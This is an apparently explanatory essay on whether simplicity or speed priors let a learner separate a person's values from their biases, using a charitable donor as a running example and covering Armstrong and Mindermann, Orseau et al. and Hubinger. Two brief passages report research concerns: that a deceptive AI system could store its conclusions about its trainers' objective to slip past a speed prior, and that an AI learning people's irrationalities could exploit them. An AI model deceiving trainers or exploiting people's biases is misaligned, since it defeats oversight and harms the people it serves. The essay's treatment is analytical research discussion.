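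A commenter called Veedrac objected that this result is about abstract pairs, whereas real people are physical systems. Somebody who competently pursues a good outcome might be physically simpler than somebody who pursues a bad one with perfectly inverted competence. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that having a preference is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a physical fact about a person. We find one interpretation natural because evolution gave us machinery for empathy, much as "Thor is angry" once seemed a simpler account of lightning than electromagnetism. A learner without that machinery would find other interpretations simpler.

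Veedrac's objection identifies something the proof leaves out, because two people with the same policy can differ internally. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in another appendix. Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might see that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or that it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half. This would tell us what she wants if the variables mean what their names suggest. But brains don't have named variables, so somebody would still have to decide which activity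 represents winning and which represents wanting to win.

### What changes when running time costs something

The program for $(p_g, R_\pi)$ is short but could be slow. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider two measures that include running time, based on Levin's cost and the linear-time cost:

$$Kt(p,R) = \min\{\ell(p) + \ell(R) + \log_2 t(p(R))\},$$

$$KT(p,R) = \min\{\ell(p) + \ell(R) + t(p(R))\}.$$

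Here $\ell$ is program length, as before, and $t(p(R))$ is the time that the planner takes when it runs on the reward function.

Neither measure puts the indifferent planner at a disadvantage. This planner doesn't use the reward function, so $(p_\pi, 0)$ takes no longer to run than the policy alone. Every other pair must also produce the policy, so none can score better than the policy itself by more than a small constant. A learner that penalises computation time therefore still ranks the hypothesis that the person has no values close to the top.

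To find the best action, the greedy planner computes the reward of each one in turn, and each time $R_\pi$ has to run the whole policy to check whether that is the action the donor would take. Armstrong and Mindermann call this very inefficient but give no figure, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose the donor has 16 possible actions: giving to one of fifteen charities or keeping her money. The greedy planner then runs her policy 16 times for each decision, and since $\log_2 16 = 4$, $Kt$ adds 4 bits for the extra time. It adds the same for the anti-greedy planner. If the three degenerate pairs are equally long, a learner that ignores time gives each of them a third of their combined weight. A learner with the Levin prior gives 89 percent to $(p_\pi, 0)$ and splits the remaining 11 percent equally between the other two.

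The time penalty therefore slightly favours the hypothesis that the donor has no values. This bias grows with the number of actions, reaching 10 bits for 1,024 actions, but a more efficient planner can reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann cap rewards at 1, so a greedy planner could stop as soon as it found an action that scored 1. With 16 actions in random order, it would run the policy 8.5 times on average and incur a penalty of about 3.1 bits. Under $KT$ the bias is much larger. If the policy takes 1,000 steps, the 15 unnecessary runs add 15,000 steps, and therefore 15,000 bits.

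Armstrong and Mindermann have a way to speed up the greedy planner on $R_\pi$ if planners may read the reward function's source code. They write the program for $R_\pi$ as a recognisable wrapper around the program for the policy. Given a situation and an action, the wrapper runs the policy on the situation and returns 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. They then modify the greedy planner to check the source code for this wrapper. If the planner finds it, it extracts the policy, runs it once and outputs the result. Otherwise, it compares actions in the ordinary way. The modified planner gives the same output as the original for every reward function, so it is still the greedy planner, but on $R_\pi$ it takes only slightly longer than the policy.

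This is mathematically legitimate, because Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner by what it outputs, not by how it works. But it looks like a trick, because when the modified planner is given $R_\pi$, it compares nothing and does what the indifferent planner would do. A designer could restore the 4-bit penalty by forbidding planners to read source code, but that would only move weight from two useless explanations of the donor to a third.

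The rescue is also safer under $Kt$ than under $KT$. Suppose inspecting the source code adds 30 steps to a policy that takes 1,000. This "slightly longer" running time adds about 0.04 bits under $Kt$ but 30 bits under $KT$, enough to change the odds by a factor of about a billion.

The appendix does not discuss the donor who tries to harm the poor, but a time penalty is unlikely to count against her. A program that flipped the sign of every reward as it ran would take a little longer, but one that stored the rewards with their signs already reversed and looked for the lowest instead of the highest would take no extra time. Neither $Kt$ nor $KT$ could then distinguish the two donors by speed.

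### Is the sensible decomposition any longer?

None of this proves that a learner would prefer a degenerate pair to the poverty reading. The degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest pair, but the poverty reading might be the shortest pair. To conclude that a preference for simplicity misleads the learner, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that sensible pairs are much longer than degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

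They argue that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of every such bias in every situation. If a letter suggests \$80 and the donor gives \$80 instead of her usual \$50, the pair has to specify how much of the extra \$30 is a mistake. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under $(p_\pi, 0)$ and $(p_g, R_\pi)$ she never makes a mistake, and under $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ she makes a mistake of the same size at every step.

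People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A sensible pair therefore seems to contain information about whoever is judging the donor, as well as about the donor. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, but none of their proposals has won general agreement.

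Critics reply that a sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because human behaviour is very complicated too. Perhaps the shortest program that predicts the donor works by running an inattentive planner on a concern for the poor. The degenerate pairs all need a program for her policy, so the shortest of them would contain this one plus a few extra instructions. It would therefore be slightly longer than the sensible pair, which is consistent with the proof.

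A standard identity about Kolmogorov complexity helps to locate the disagreement. Let $K$ stand for this complexity, and let $\pi^{*}$ be the shortest program for the donor's policy. Because a pair determines its policy,

$$K(p,R) \approx K(\pi) + K(p,R \mid \pi^{*}),$$

up to a small constant. The last term is the number of extra bits needed to write down the pair for somebody who already has $\pi^{*}$. If $\pi^{*}$ works by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, the last term is only the few bits that mark where one ends and the other begins. If $\pi^{*}$ has some other structure, such as a large tangle of habits, the last term could be thousands of bits.

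We can't tell which of these is true from the intricacy of human biases, because the biases affect behaviour and $\pi^{*}$ may already encode them. The long search for a simple method is also weak evidence, since nobody has had $\pi^{*}$ to examine. Disagreements between judges are better evidence. If an American and an Indian observer divide the same policy differently, at most one of their divisions can be part of the structure of $\pi^{*}$, and the learner will need extra bits to arrive at the other. The reviewer of the Armstrong and Mindermann draft also objected to this step, saying the draft assumed without justification that a person's biases remain complex once we know the policy. The reviewer found the reply to this objection convincing and raised the paper's score.

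In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong later put the conjecture more simply, saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than even the full policy, so the learner must get the rest from somewhere else. His *toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a small example. Somebody bids €40 for one kind of chocolate and €30 for another, but bids €10 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60 and €10 less if the number was 0. The number may bias the bidder, or the bidder may be perfectly rational and enjoy naming figures close to ones they have just heard. The bidder might also be reacting to the words "sweet" and "sour" rather than to the taste. Six pairs of bidder and preference produce the same bids, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, more bits.

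This example shows that the bids don't determine the preferences, but not that the right pair is longer than its five rivals, which the conjecture requires. Armstrong considers an experiment that might help, in which the bidder chooses the number the auctioneer mentions. The rational bidder would choose 0, to enjoy naming a low price, while a biased bidder who knew about the bias would choose their own valuation. The fully rational account can explain the second choice only by adding a rather strange desire, which makes it look more complicated. Armstrong answers that it looks that way only because we already assume that people want money and try to correct their biases. He maintains that full rationality becomes the simpler account as we consider more situations, but the theorem guarantees only that it stays within $c$ bits of the simplest.

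### Would the same argument rule out physics?

Critics also say that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, which most of us don't conclude. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. Somebody could instead propose a void as the initial condition and a single law under which everything that ever happened then happens. This theory is degenerate in the same way as $(p_\pi, 0)$, and it is only slightly longer than the best physical theory, because it can use that theory to generate the history.

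*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why Armstrong thinks preferences differ from theories in physics. Suppose tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the angel theory from Einstein's, but an engineer would get the same results with either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI that maximises one will act very differently from an AI that maximises the other. A reader's comment there gives an example. One account treats a person's coffee drinking as a mistake, so a helpful machine would help them cut down. Another treats their failure to take heroin as the mistake, on the grounds that they would want it once they had tried it.

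Physicists need the right division to work out what would have happened if the moon had been twice as heavy, because a law that merely lists the history doesn't cover that case. The donor's complete policy already covers every situation she might face, including those in which somebody gives her good advice. But it doesn't specify what a better planner would do on her behalf. Each decomposition gives its own answer to that question, and no observation of her behaviour can check that answer.

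Another reason to doubt that the sensible pair is the shortest is that many pairs may have about the same length. If there are $N$ of them and being sensible is unrelated to being short, the sensible pair has about a $1/N$ chance of being the shortest. In physics we can expect the two to be related, because the same laws seem to operate whatever the initial conditions. But a brain may contain nothing that resembles a single reward function, in which case the shortest program for the donor's behaviour might have no planner or reward function in it at all. One possible answer is that many of the $N$ rivals are just the sensible pair with a pointless twist, which makes them longer. This answer works well enough against a double negation, but not against a rival that classifies different things as mistakes, as the heroin account does.

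Nobody seems to have published a formal proof or refutation of the conjecture. Later theory has mostly examined instead how much a learner can infer once it assumes a particular kind of planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines this and also covers learners that assume the wrong kind. Even assuming the right kind may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when agents discount the future hyperbolically, as people seem to, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

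### A speed prior for a finite mind

Some who think simplicity might be sufficient would prefer a speed prior to a pure description-length prior. A human brain is finite and makes decisions fairly quickly, so the program that generates the donor's behaviour can't be very slow. A description-length prior doesn't penalise slow programs. It could therefore favour an absurd explanation of why she gives to charity, such as a short program that simulates an entire universe, waits for the inhabitants to write out her policy, and copies what they wrote.

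A logarithmic time penalty might not be enough to exclude the simulation. If the simulation takes $10^{120}$ steps, its time penalty under the Levin prior is only about 400 bits. If a realistic program for the donor's policy is a million bits long and the simulation takes ten thousand bits to specify, the Levin prior still strongly favours the simulation. Schmidhuber's speed prior, which counts length twice, favours it even more. Only a much steeper penalty, such as $KT$, would reliably eliminate it.

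If the time penalty did lead the learner to the program that the person's brain runs, the learner would have an excellent model of her behaviour, but it would still have to decide which parts of the program are values to promote and which are limitations to overcome. The time penalty could not settle this, because the indifferent planner could run the same program at the same speed.

Choosing between short explanations can also be uncomfortable for people who trust simplicity. Suppose the explanation that the donor wants to help the poor fits her record only if we add that she is busy, finds comparisons dull and forgets last year's research. A rival explanation, that she wants to look generous, fits equally well with no additions. Some of us will use something like Occam's razor to conclude that she doesn't really care about the poor. Others will still believe the longer explanation, for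 some reason other than its length.

### What her own account of her mistakes can add

The donor might tell us that she ought to compare charities but never gets round to it. Her statement seems to be evidence about the decomposition itself, and seems to contradict any explanation in which she wants nothing or never makes mistakes. Statements like this are also common, since people complain about their own weak will, psychologists write papers about bias, and novelists describe characters who ruin their lives.

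Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, replies that a learner can treat all of this as more behaviour. We don't take a dishonest politician's speech literally, and a learner has no reason to take the donor literally until it knows something about what people mean and when they are sincere. Her complete policy already includes the sentence about comparing charities. The indifferent planner produces the sentence without any reward for it, and the greedy planner produces it because $R_\pi$ rewards her for saying it. So her words don't exclude either pair, and they become evidence about her values only if the learner assumes that people's reports of their own mistakes are at least roughly true.

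Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They call the premise needed here a normative assumption. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the same argument to newer methods that train AI on people's choices, rankings and corrections. It concludes that more of the same data can't supply the missing premise, and that even assuming a person has a utility function to discover is a normative commitment.

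How many assumptions a learner needs is an open question. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples might be enough, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". With a rough idea of what a preference is, the learner could begin to understand psychology papers as their authors intended, which would teach it far more than the examples did. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring looks much like a preference for certain numbers, and moral feelings about purity seem to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. In that case, the learner would do well on cases close to its examples and badly on everything else, however intelligent it was.

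Assuming that people are at least weakly rational helps less than it seems to. It counts against the hypothesis that the donor hates everything she does, but it doesn't count against $(p_\pi, 0)$ or $(p_g, R_\pi)$, since she is perfectly rational under both. Assuming that she sometimes makes mistakes would exclude both, and specifying which of her gifts were mistakes would exclude more.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same preferences but different biases, the differences between them should reveal those biases. We could show the donor last year's gifts beside a list of alternatives and ask which she would endorse. If she consistently picks the charity that does most for the poor, the learner has some reason to treat the influence of the latest letter as a bias. The learner must still assume that her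 preferences are the same when she gives and when she approves, and Martin expects that it would also need some labelled biases, though perhaps fewer than otherwise. Methods that estimate the penalty on thinking from data also rely on assumptions.

A learner that does separate the donor's values from her mistakes could also use those mistakes to take advantage of her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that knowledge of people's irrationalities allows an AI to exploit them. A system that had learned when the donor paid her bills would only have to make sure that its own letter arrived last.

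## When does a time penalty favour the heuristic model of a person?

A time penalty can affect whether a learner prefers a heuristic or a reasoner model of the donor, but the learner can't use it to identify which parts of her behaviour express her values.

### The threshold under each prior

Let $\ell_h$ and $t_h$ be the length and running time of the heuristic model, and $\ell_r$ and $t_r$ those of the reasoner model. Under the Levin prior, $S_{Kt}$, the heuristic model has more weight if

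$$\frac{2^{-\ell_h}}{t_h} > \frac{2^{-\ell_r}}{t_r}.$$

Taking base-2 logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\ell_h - \ell_r < \log_2 \frac{t_r}{t_h}.$$

The left side is the number of extra bits in the heuristic model. The right side is the number of times its running time would have to double to match the reasoner model's. Schmidhuber's speed prior, $S_{Fast}$, counts length twice, which halves the right side. Under the linear-time cost, $KT$, the right side is the difference $t_r - t_h$, and under a description-length prior it is zero.

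A time penalty often doesn't change which model ranks first, because the heuristic model is already shorter. For example, "Give to whichever charity asked last" probably takes fewer bits to describe than a concern for the poor combined with a careless planner. The rule would then rank first under all of these priors, and the penalty would only widen its lead. The penalty can change the order only when the reasoner model is shorter but slower. That could happen if someone has a simple aim but acts on it differently in many situations, so that predicting them would take a long list of rules.

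Nobody has measured these quantities for a real person, so this example uses invented numbers. A reasoner model is 500 bits long. It searches ten moves ahead with four options at each move, so it examines $4^{10} = 2^{20}$ sequences, or about a million, and each sequence takes one step. A heuristic model of the same person is 510 bits long and takes one step in total. The table gives each model's total penalty in bits, and the model with the lower total is favoured.

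| Prior or cost | Reasoner model | Heuristic model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior, $M$ | 500 | 510 | Reasoner, by 10 bits |
| Levin prior, $S_{Kt}$ | 500 + 20 = 520 | 510 + 0 = 510 | Heuristic, by 10 bits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, $S_{Fast}$ | 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 | 1,020 + 0 = 1,020 | Tie |
| Linear-time cost, $KT$ | 500 + 1,048,576 = 1,049,076 | 510 + 1 = 511 | Heuristic, by 1,048,565 bits |

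Replacing the Solomonoff prior with $S_{Kt}$ therefore changes the odds from 1,024 to 1 for the reasoner to 1,024 to 1 for the heuristic.

A reasoner model that looks $d$ moves ahead with $b$ options at each move has a penalty of $d \log_2 b$ bits under $S_{Kt}$. With four options, this is 2 bits per move. If the lengths stay the same, $S_{Kt}$ favours the heuristic model of anyone who looks more than five moves ahead. For $S_{Fast}$ the threshold is more than ten moves, and for $KT$ it is two or more. A learner using $S_{Kt}$ could therefore be right about a person who plans three moves ahead but mistake a person who plans eight moves ahead for someone who follows rules.

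The penalty is also larger for people who think about what others will do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe two mice racing for a piece of cheese. A mouse that sees its rival walking away from the cheese has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. If two people each choose among four options at every move, each move has 16 possible combinations. Searching ten moves ahead then takes $2^{40}$ steps, and the penalty under $S_{Kt}$ doubles to 40 bits.

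A designer could reduce these penalties by counting only steps that have to happen one after another. A knockout tournament among $2^{20}$ sequences takes 20 rounds. A logarithmic penalty on rounds would be 4.3 bits, and the reasoner model would still lead by 5.7 bits. A linear penalty on rounds would put the heuristic model ahead by 9 bits instead of a million.

### What happens as data accumulate

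Now suppose the heuristic model predicts the person slightly worse, by an average of 0.01 bits per decision. This could happen if the two models gave the same predictions for 499 decisions out of 500, and for the remaining one the heuristic model gave the person's actual choice 1/32 of the probability that the reasoner model gave it. That decision would provide 5 bits of evidence for the reasoner model, and the others would provide none.

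Under $S_{Kt}$, the heuristic model starts 10 bits ahead, but the reasoner model gains 10 bits per 1,000 decisions, so it catches up after 1,000 decisions and is 10 bits ahead after 2,000. Under $S_{Fast}$, the models start level and the reasoner model gains 20 bits over the first 1,000 decisions, because $S_{Fast}$ also gives double weight to the bits that correct wrong predictions.

The donor would need more than 83 years to make a thousand monthly gifts. But the number of decisions matters less than whether the models predict different choices in some of them. If a learner could arrange two of these revealing decisions, they would provide the same 10 bits.

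The evidence eventually outweighs the logarithmic penalty because the difference between the two models' penalties stays fixed. Over $n$ decisions, the reasoner model takes $2^{20} \times n$ steps and the heuristic model takes $n$, so the reasoner model is always $2^{20}$ times slower and its penalty is always 20 bits larger. The evidence can outweigh even a growing penalty. Suppose the donor receives one letter per decision and the reasoner model repeats its search for every letter she has ever received, so that her hundredth decision takes a hundred searches. The model's extra penalty then increases with the logarithm of $n$, while the evidence increases in proportion to $n$, so the evidence catches up after about 2,000 decisions instead of 1,000.

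With a linear penalty on total running time, by contrast, each decision adds about a million steps to the gap between the models, and so about a million bits to the heuristic model's lead. The same decision adds only 0.01 bits of evidence for the reasoner model, so the reasoner model can never catch up.

A time penalty can also favour a program that treats people's choices as random. For choices among four options, this program needs 2 bits per decision to record what the person did. Under a linear penalty of one bit per step, any model that takes more than two steps longer per decision will eventually score worse than this program, however well it predicts. The learner would then conclude that people choose at random, unless some very fast rule predicted their choices better.

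The original definition of $KT$ is less extreme, because it counts only the time needed to compute any single symbol of the record. If we treat each decision as one symbol, the penalty stays at about a million bits and the reasoner model catches up after 105 million decisions. At a hundred decisions a day, that would take nearly 2,900 years. A designer could instead penalise each step by less than one bit. For 0.01 bits of evidence per decision to outweigh a million extra steps, the penalty on total running time would have to be below one bit per 105 million steps.

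If both models fit all the data equally well, the odds under $S_{Kt}$ remain 1,024 to 1 in favour of the heuristic model, however long the learner watches. The models may then differ only in what they predict the person would choose with more time to think. The reasoner model contains a number that sets how far it looks ahead, and we can raise it from ten to twelve to see whether the choice changes. The heuristic model contains no such number, so it predicts the same choice however long the person has.

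### Agents that plan for free

So far the learner has penalised the reasoner model for all the planning it does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) show how the result can change when planning is not penalised. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

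The method assigns half of the prior weight to devices as a group and half to agents, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle is modelled as a device, its next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. When it is modelled as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes.

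When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description led by about 28 bits. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description led by about 10 bits. The agent description also led when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because few simple rules would have got it there. When the moves were random, the method gave the device description a probability of 92 percent.

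In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent description fitted better by about 49 bits if agents could switch goals, but the device description fitted better by about 40 bits if they had to keep the same goal throughout. A learner that assumes people never change goals may therefore infer that a person who changes goals has none.

These tests didn't use a speed prior. Orseau and colleagues consider one as a computable alternative for devices, but notice a problem. They calculate an agent's behaviour using the Bellman equation, which finds the value of an action from the value of the situations it leads to. The agent isn't penalised for the time this calculation takes, while a device is penalised for its running time, so "everything may look like an agent".

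In the worked example, the reasoner model would score 500 under $S_{Kt}$ instead of 520 if planning added nothing to its time penalty. It would then lead the heuristic model by 10 bits instead of trailing by 10, even though the person's behaviour and the heuristic model's penalty were unchanged.

Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the agent's goal $u$ twice, which changes its weight from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. This makes agents less probable, but by an amount that doesn't depend on how much planning they do. A 20-bit goal gets an extra 20-bit penalty whether pursuing it takes ten steps or a trillion. A complicated goal that someone can pursue without planning therefore gets a larger penalty than a simple one that requires planning years ahead.

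How well the correction prevents a plain rule from passing as an agent depends on which measure applies to devices. A device that is $\ell$ bits long and runs for $t$ steps can also be described, using $c$ more bits, as an agent whose goal is to do whatever that device does. If planning time carries no penalty and $S_{Kt}$ applies to devices, the agent description scores better whenever $\log_2 t > c$. With $c = 10$, this includes every rule that takes more than 1,024 steps. After the correction, the agent description scores better only if $\log_2 t > \ell + 2c$, which for a 510-bit rule means more than $2^{530}$ steps. But if $S_{Fast}$ applies to devices, their length already counts twice, so even after the correction the agent description scores better whenever $\log_2 t > 2c$, or after about a million steps with $c = 10$.

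Leaving planning time unpenalised isn't always a mistake. Orseau and colleagues say the classification is relative to an observer and depends partly on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of description. A learner with a very fast planner could reasonably treat planning as taking little time. But its view of the donor would then depend on its own hardware. If an engineer installed a slower planner, the learner might infer from the same behaviour that the donor had been following a rule.

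### Can behaviour separate agents from non-agents?

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. They prove that every deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment.

The proof constructs the environment from the policy. Suppose the donor's rule is to give to whichever charity asked last. She wants "success" at least once, and believes that each month has a three in four chance of bringing it until she first breaks the rule, after which it is impossible. If she follows the rule for ever, she is certain to succeed, since the chance of failing for $n$ months in a row is $(1/4)^n$. If she breaks it in any month, there is some chance that she hasn't succeeded yet and never will. Her rule is therefore the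 only optimal policy. The same construction works for a thermostat.

It doesn't work for random behaviour, but a person with limited abilities may have a good reason to behave randomly. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a driver who must leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, so the best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. A learner that ignored the driver's poor memory might infer that the driver has no goal.

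The theorem shows how much the grid test relied on its list of goals, though not that the test was wrong. The list included reaching a balloon but not running in circles. If circling had been a permitted goal, the triangle that ran in circles could have counted as an agent. Somebody has to choose the list or the prior over goals, because behaviour alone doesn't determine either.

A preference for short descriptions helps only a little. The donor's imaginary environment has to contain her whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than the rule itself, but it needn't be much longer either, as with the degenerate decompositions. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which beliefs and goals are consistent with behaviour but not which are more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to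 explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that the missing criterion involves limits on people's ability to think.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even by examining a system's internal states. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for some can't do better than one wandering at random. They also discuss a more practical proposal to measure what a system can do in controlled conditions and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities. For the donor, this would mean testing whether she can compare charities before drawing conclusions from the fact that she doesn't. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*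 (2026) similarly argues that we need to know how a system could act under other conditions, because its circumstances may have prevented it from acting that way.

### Conclusions the person reached earlier

A person who has already worked out what to do can act quickly. Suppose a different donor spent an evening comparing charities ten years ago and has given to the same one every month since. She acts as fast as somebody following a rule, and her gifts look the same as theirs, even though her rule came from her aims.

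A reasoner model can represent this by searching once and storing the answer. Over $n$ identical decisions it takes about $2^{20} + n$ steps, compared with $n$ for the heuristic model. Its extra penalty under $S_{Kt}$ is therefore

$$\log_2\left(1 + \frac{2^{20}}{n}\right).$$

This is 20 bits for one decision, about 10 bits for a thousand and 1 bit for a million. If storing the answer adds nothing to the model's length, the 500-bit reasoner overtakes the 510-bit heuristic after about 1,025 decisions, even though both predict every gift perfectly. If the instructions for storing the answer add 5 bits, the change takes about 34,000 decisions. Under $KT$ with total running time, the reasoner model's penalty stays at about a million bits instead of growing by a million with every decision.

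Hubinger makes a related point about AI systems in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Some researchers hoped that a speed prior would make deceptive systems less likely, because a deceptive system must work out that pursuing its trainers' objective serves its own plans, as well as how to pursue that objective. Hubinger replies that the system could store its conclusions about the objective, so the time penalty would cover only the time needed to look them up.

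A learner could also write the plan directly into its model instead of searching for it. A plan of ten moves with four options each takes 20 bits to specify, which is exactly the penalty under $S_{Kt}$ for searching through all the possible plans. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) proves more generally that, for problems whose solutions a machine can check, the logarithm of the greatest speed-up past data can provide equals the amount of information the data share with the solution. Each relevant bit the solver has stored can therefore halve its search time.

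This theorem is about ideal problem-solvers, not people, but it gives us a reason not to equate speed with a lack of thought. Someone who quickly finds good answers to hard problems must have got the information from somewhere, perhaps from earlier reasoning, other people or evolution. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A learner with a strong time penalty might still prefer the list, because the network's moves are quick to compute from the list and slow to compute from the goal.

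Brains seem to store conclusions too. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* describes a widely used account in which the brain saves computation by reusing earlier decisions, and makes mistakes when these are out of date. An extreme example is a rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants. In a simulation in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, an agent skips the rest of its planning if it expects to reach a situation where a stored policy has a probability above 0.9. Otherwise it recalculates the policies' values.

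People might also combine storage with search. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* models a planner that explores the possibilities where further thought is most likely to help and uses stored values for the rest. In the worked example, a model that searched only three moves ahead would take 64 steps and have a time penalty of 6 bits. It would beat the heuristic model under $S_{Kt}$ if the stored values added less than 4 bits to its length. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out partial planning, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 sets of values, so the stored values would need to follow from some simple pattern.

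Someone acting on a stored conclusion will behave differently from someone acting on a habit with no reason behind it when circumstances change. If the second donor's charity starts wasting money, she may keep giving for a while because her conclusion is out of date, but once she notices, she is likely to compare charities again. A learner whose model contains only her conclusion will predict that she carries on as before. It could be wrong about this decision, the first to reveal what she was trying to achieve, even after correctly predicting ten years of her gifts.

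### Lookup tables and unrolled loops

Hubinger argues that speed priors favour other programs that generalise badly, not just lookup tables. One kind replaces a loop, which repeats an instruction as often as necessary, with a fixed number of copies of that instruction. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. It saves the time spent checking whether to continue, but the program can't handle a case that needs more repetitions than it has copies.

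His example is a box of bouncing spheres. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions. A faster program checks only neighbours, but it fails when the spheres start to mix.

How much a speed prior favours the faster program depends on how it weighs running time against program length. For example, in a simulation of 100 spheres with six neighbours each, a program that checks every pair makes 4,950 checks at each moment, and one that checks only neighbours makes 300. Under $S_{Kt}$, the faster program saves about 4 bits, so the prior favours it only if the instructions for finding neighbours add less than that. Under $KT$, if each check takes one step, the faster program saves 4,650 bits at every moment of the simulation, so the prior almost certainly favours it.

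The same is true of lookup tables that model people. Suppose a 500-bit reasoner model correctly predicts a person's choice among four options in any situation, after a search of $2^{20}$ steps. A program that reads a table takes 100 bits, plus 2 bits for the answer in each situation. Without a time penalty, the table is shorter until it covers 200 situations. If reading an answer takes one step, $S_{Kt}$ raises this threshold to 210. This penalty therefore makes little difference to when the learner switches from memorising to reasoning. $KT$ with total running time always favours the table, because each new situation adds only 2 bits and one step for the table, but about a million steps for the reasoner.

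A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that a lookup table is often not the fastest program, because finding an entry takes time too and a simple rule can be faster. A circuit needs about 20 successive operations to find one of a million entries. If signals have to travel through physical space, the time grows with the square root or cube root of the table's size, which is 1,000 or 100 for a million entries. A rule that looks only at the latest letter doesn't need this search. Hubinger replied that for realistic tasks, the function we want the model to learn is unlikely to be as fast as a table. But for a donor who reacts to the latest letter, the rule could well be faster than a table.

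He also gives a reason to think that a time penalty might suit models of people. A brain has a lot of memory but is slow at doing one step after another, so it can store information more easily than it can carry out long chains of computation. If evolution and learning favour quick methods, a prior that also favours them may be right about people more often than one that ignores time. This supports penalising sequential steps more than it supports penalising total computation, since a brain can do many things at once. It doesn't establish how large the penalty should be.

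*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) provides an experimental parallel to unrolled loops. The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to answer questions by following a chain of facts. A standard transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers, but a looped transformer reuses the same layers, so the researchers could give it extra passes after training. One version, trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts, could follow chains of up to 19 facts when given more passes.

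The looped networks did poorly on chains longer than those in their training data when limited to the usual number of passes, but too many passes also made their answers worse. In a separate test, the networks had to combine facts that they had learned individually but never used in a chain. A looped network learned to do this, while a standard network with the same amount of computation failed completely. These results show that reusing the same steps can help a network reason further than its training required, and that running it for longer doesn't always improve its answers. They aren't a test of a speed prior, because Kohli and colleagues didn't penalise computation time.

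Now suppose the original donor does occasionally compare charities, but never more than three at a time. One model of her contains a loop that compares letters until none are left. Another, the unrolled model, contains three copies of the comparison and then stops. Both fit her record. If ten letters arrive and she has a free weekend, the loop model predicts that she will compare all ten. The unrolled model predicts that she will compare three and ignore the rest, because it contains only as many comparisons as the data required.

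$S_{Kt}$ would probably favour the loop. If checking for another letter takes as long as comparing one, unrolling the loop to remove the checks halves the running time. This lowers the time penalty by only 1 bit, while two extra copies of the comparison might add 40 bits to the program. A linear penalty on total time could favour the unrolled version after a few dozen decisions. A circuit can't contain a loop, so under a prior over circuits of a fixed size, the learner can consider only the unrolled version.

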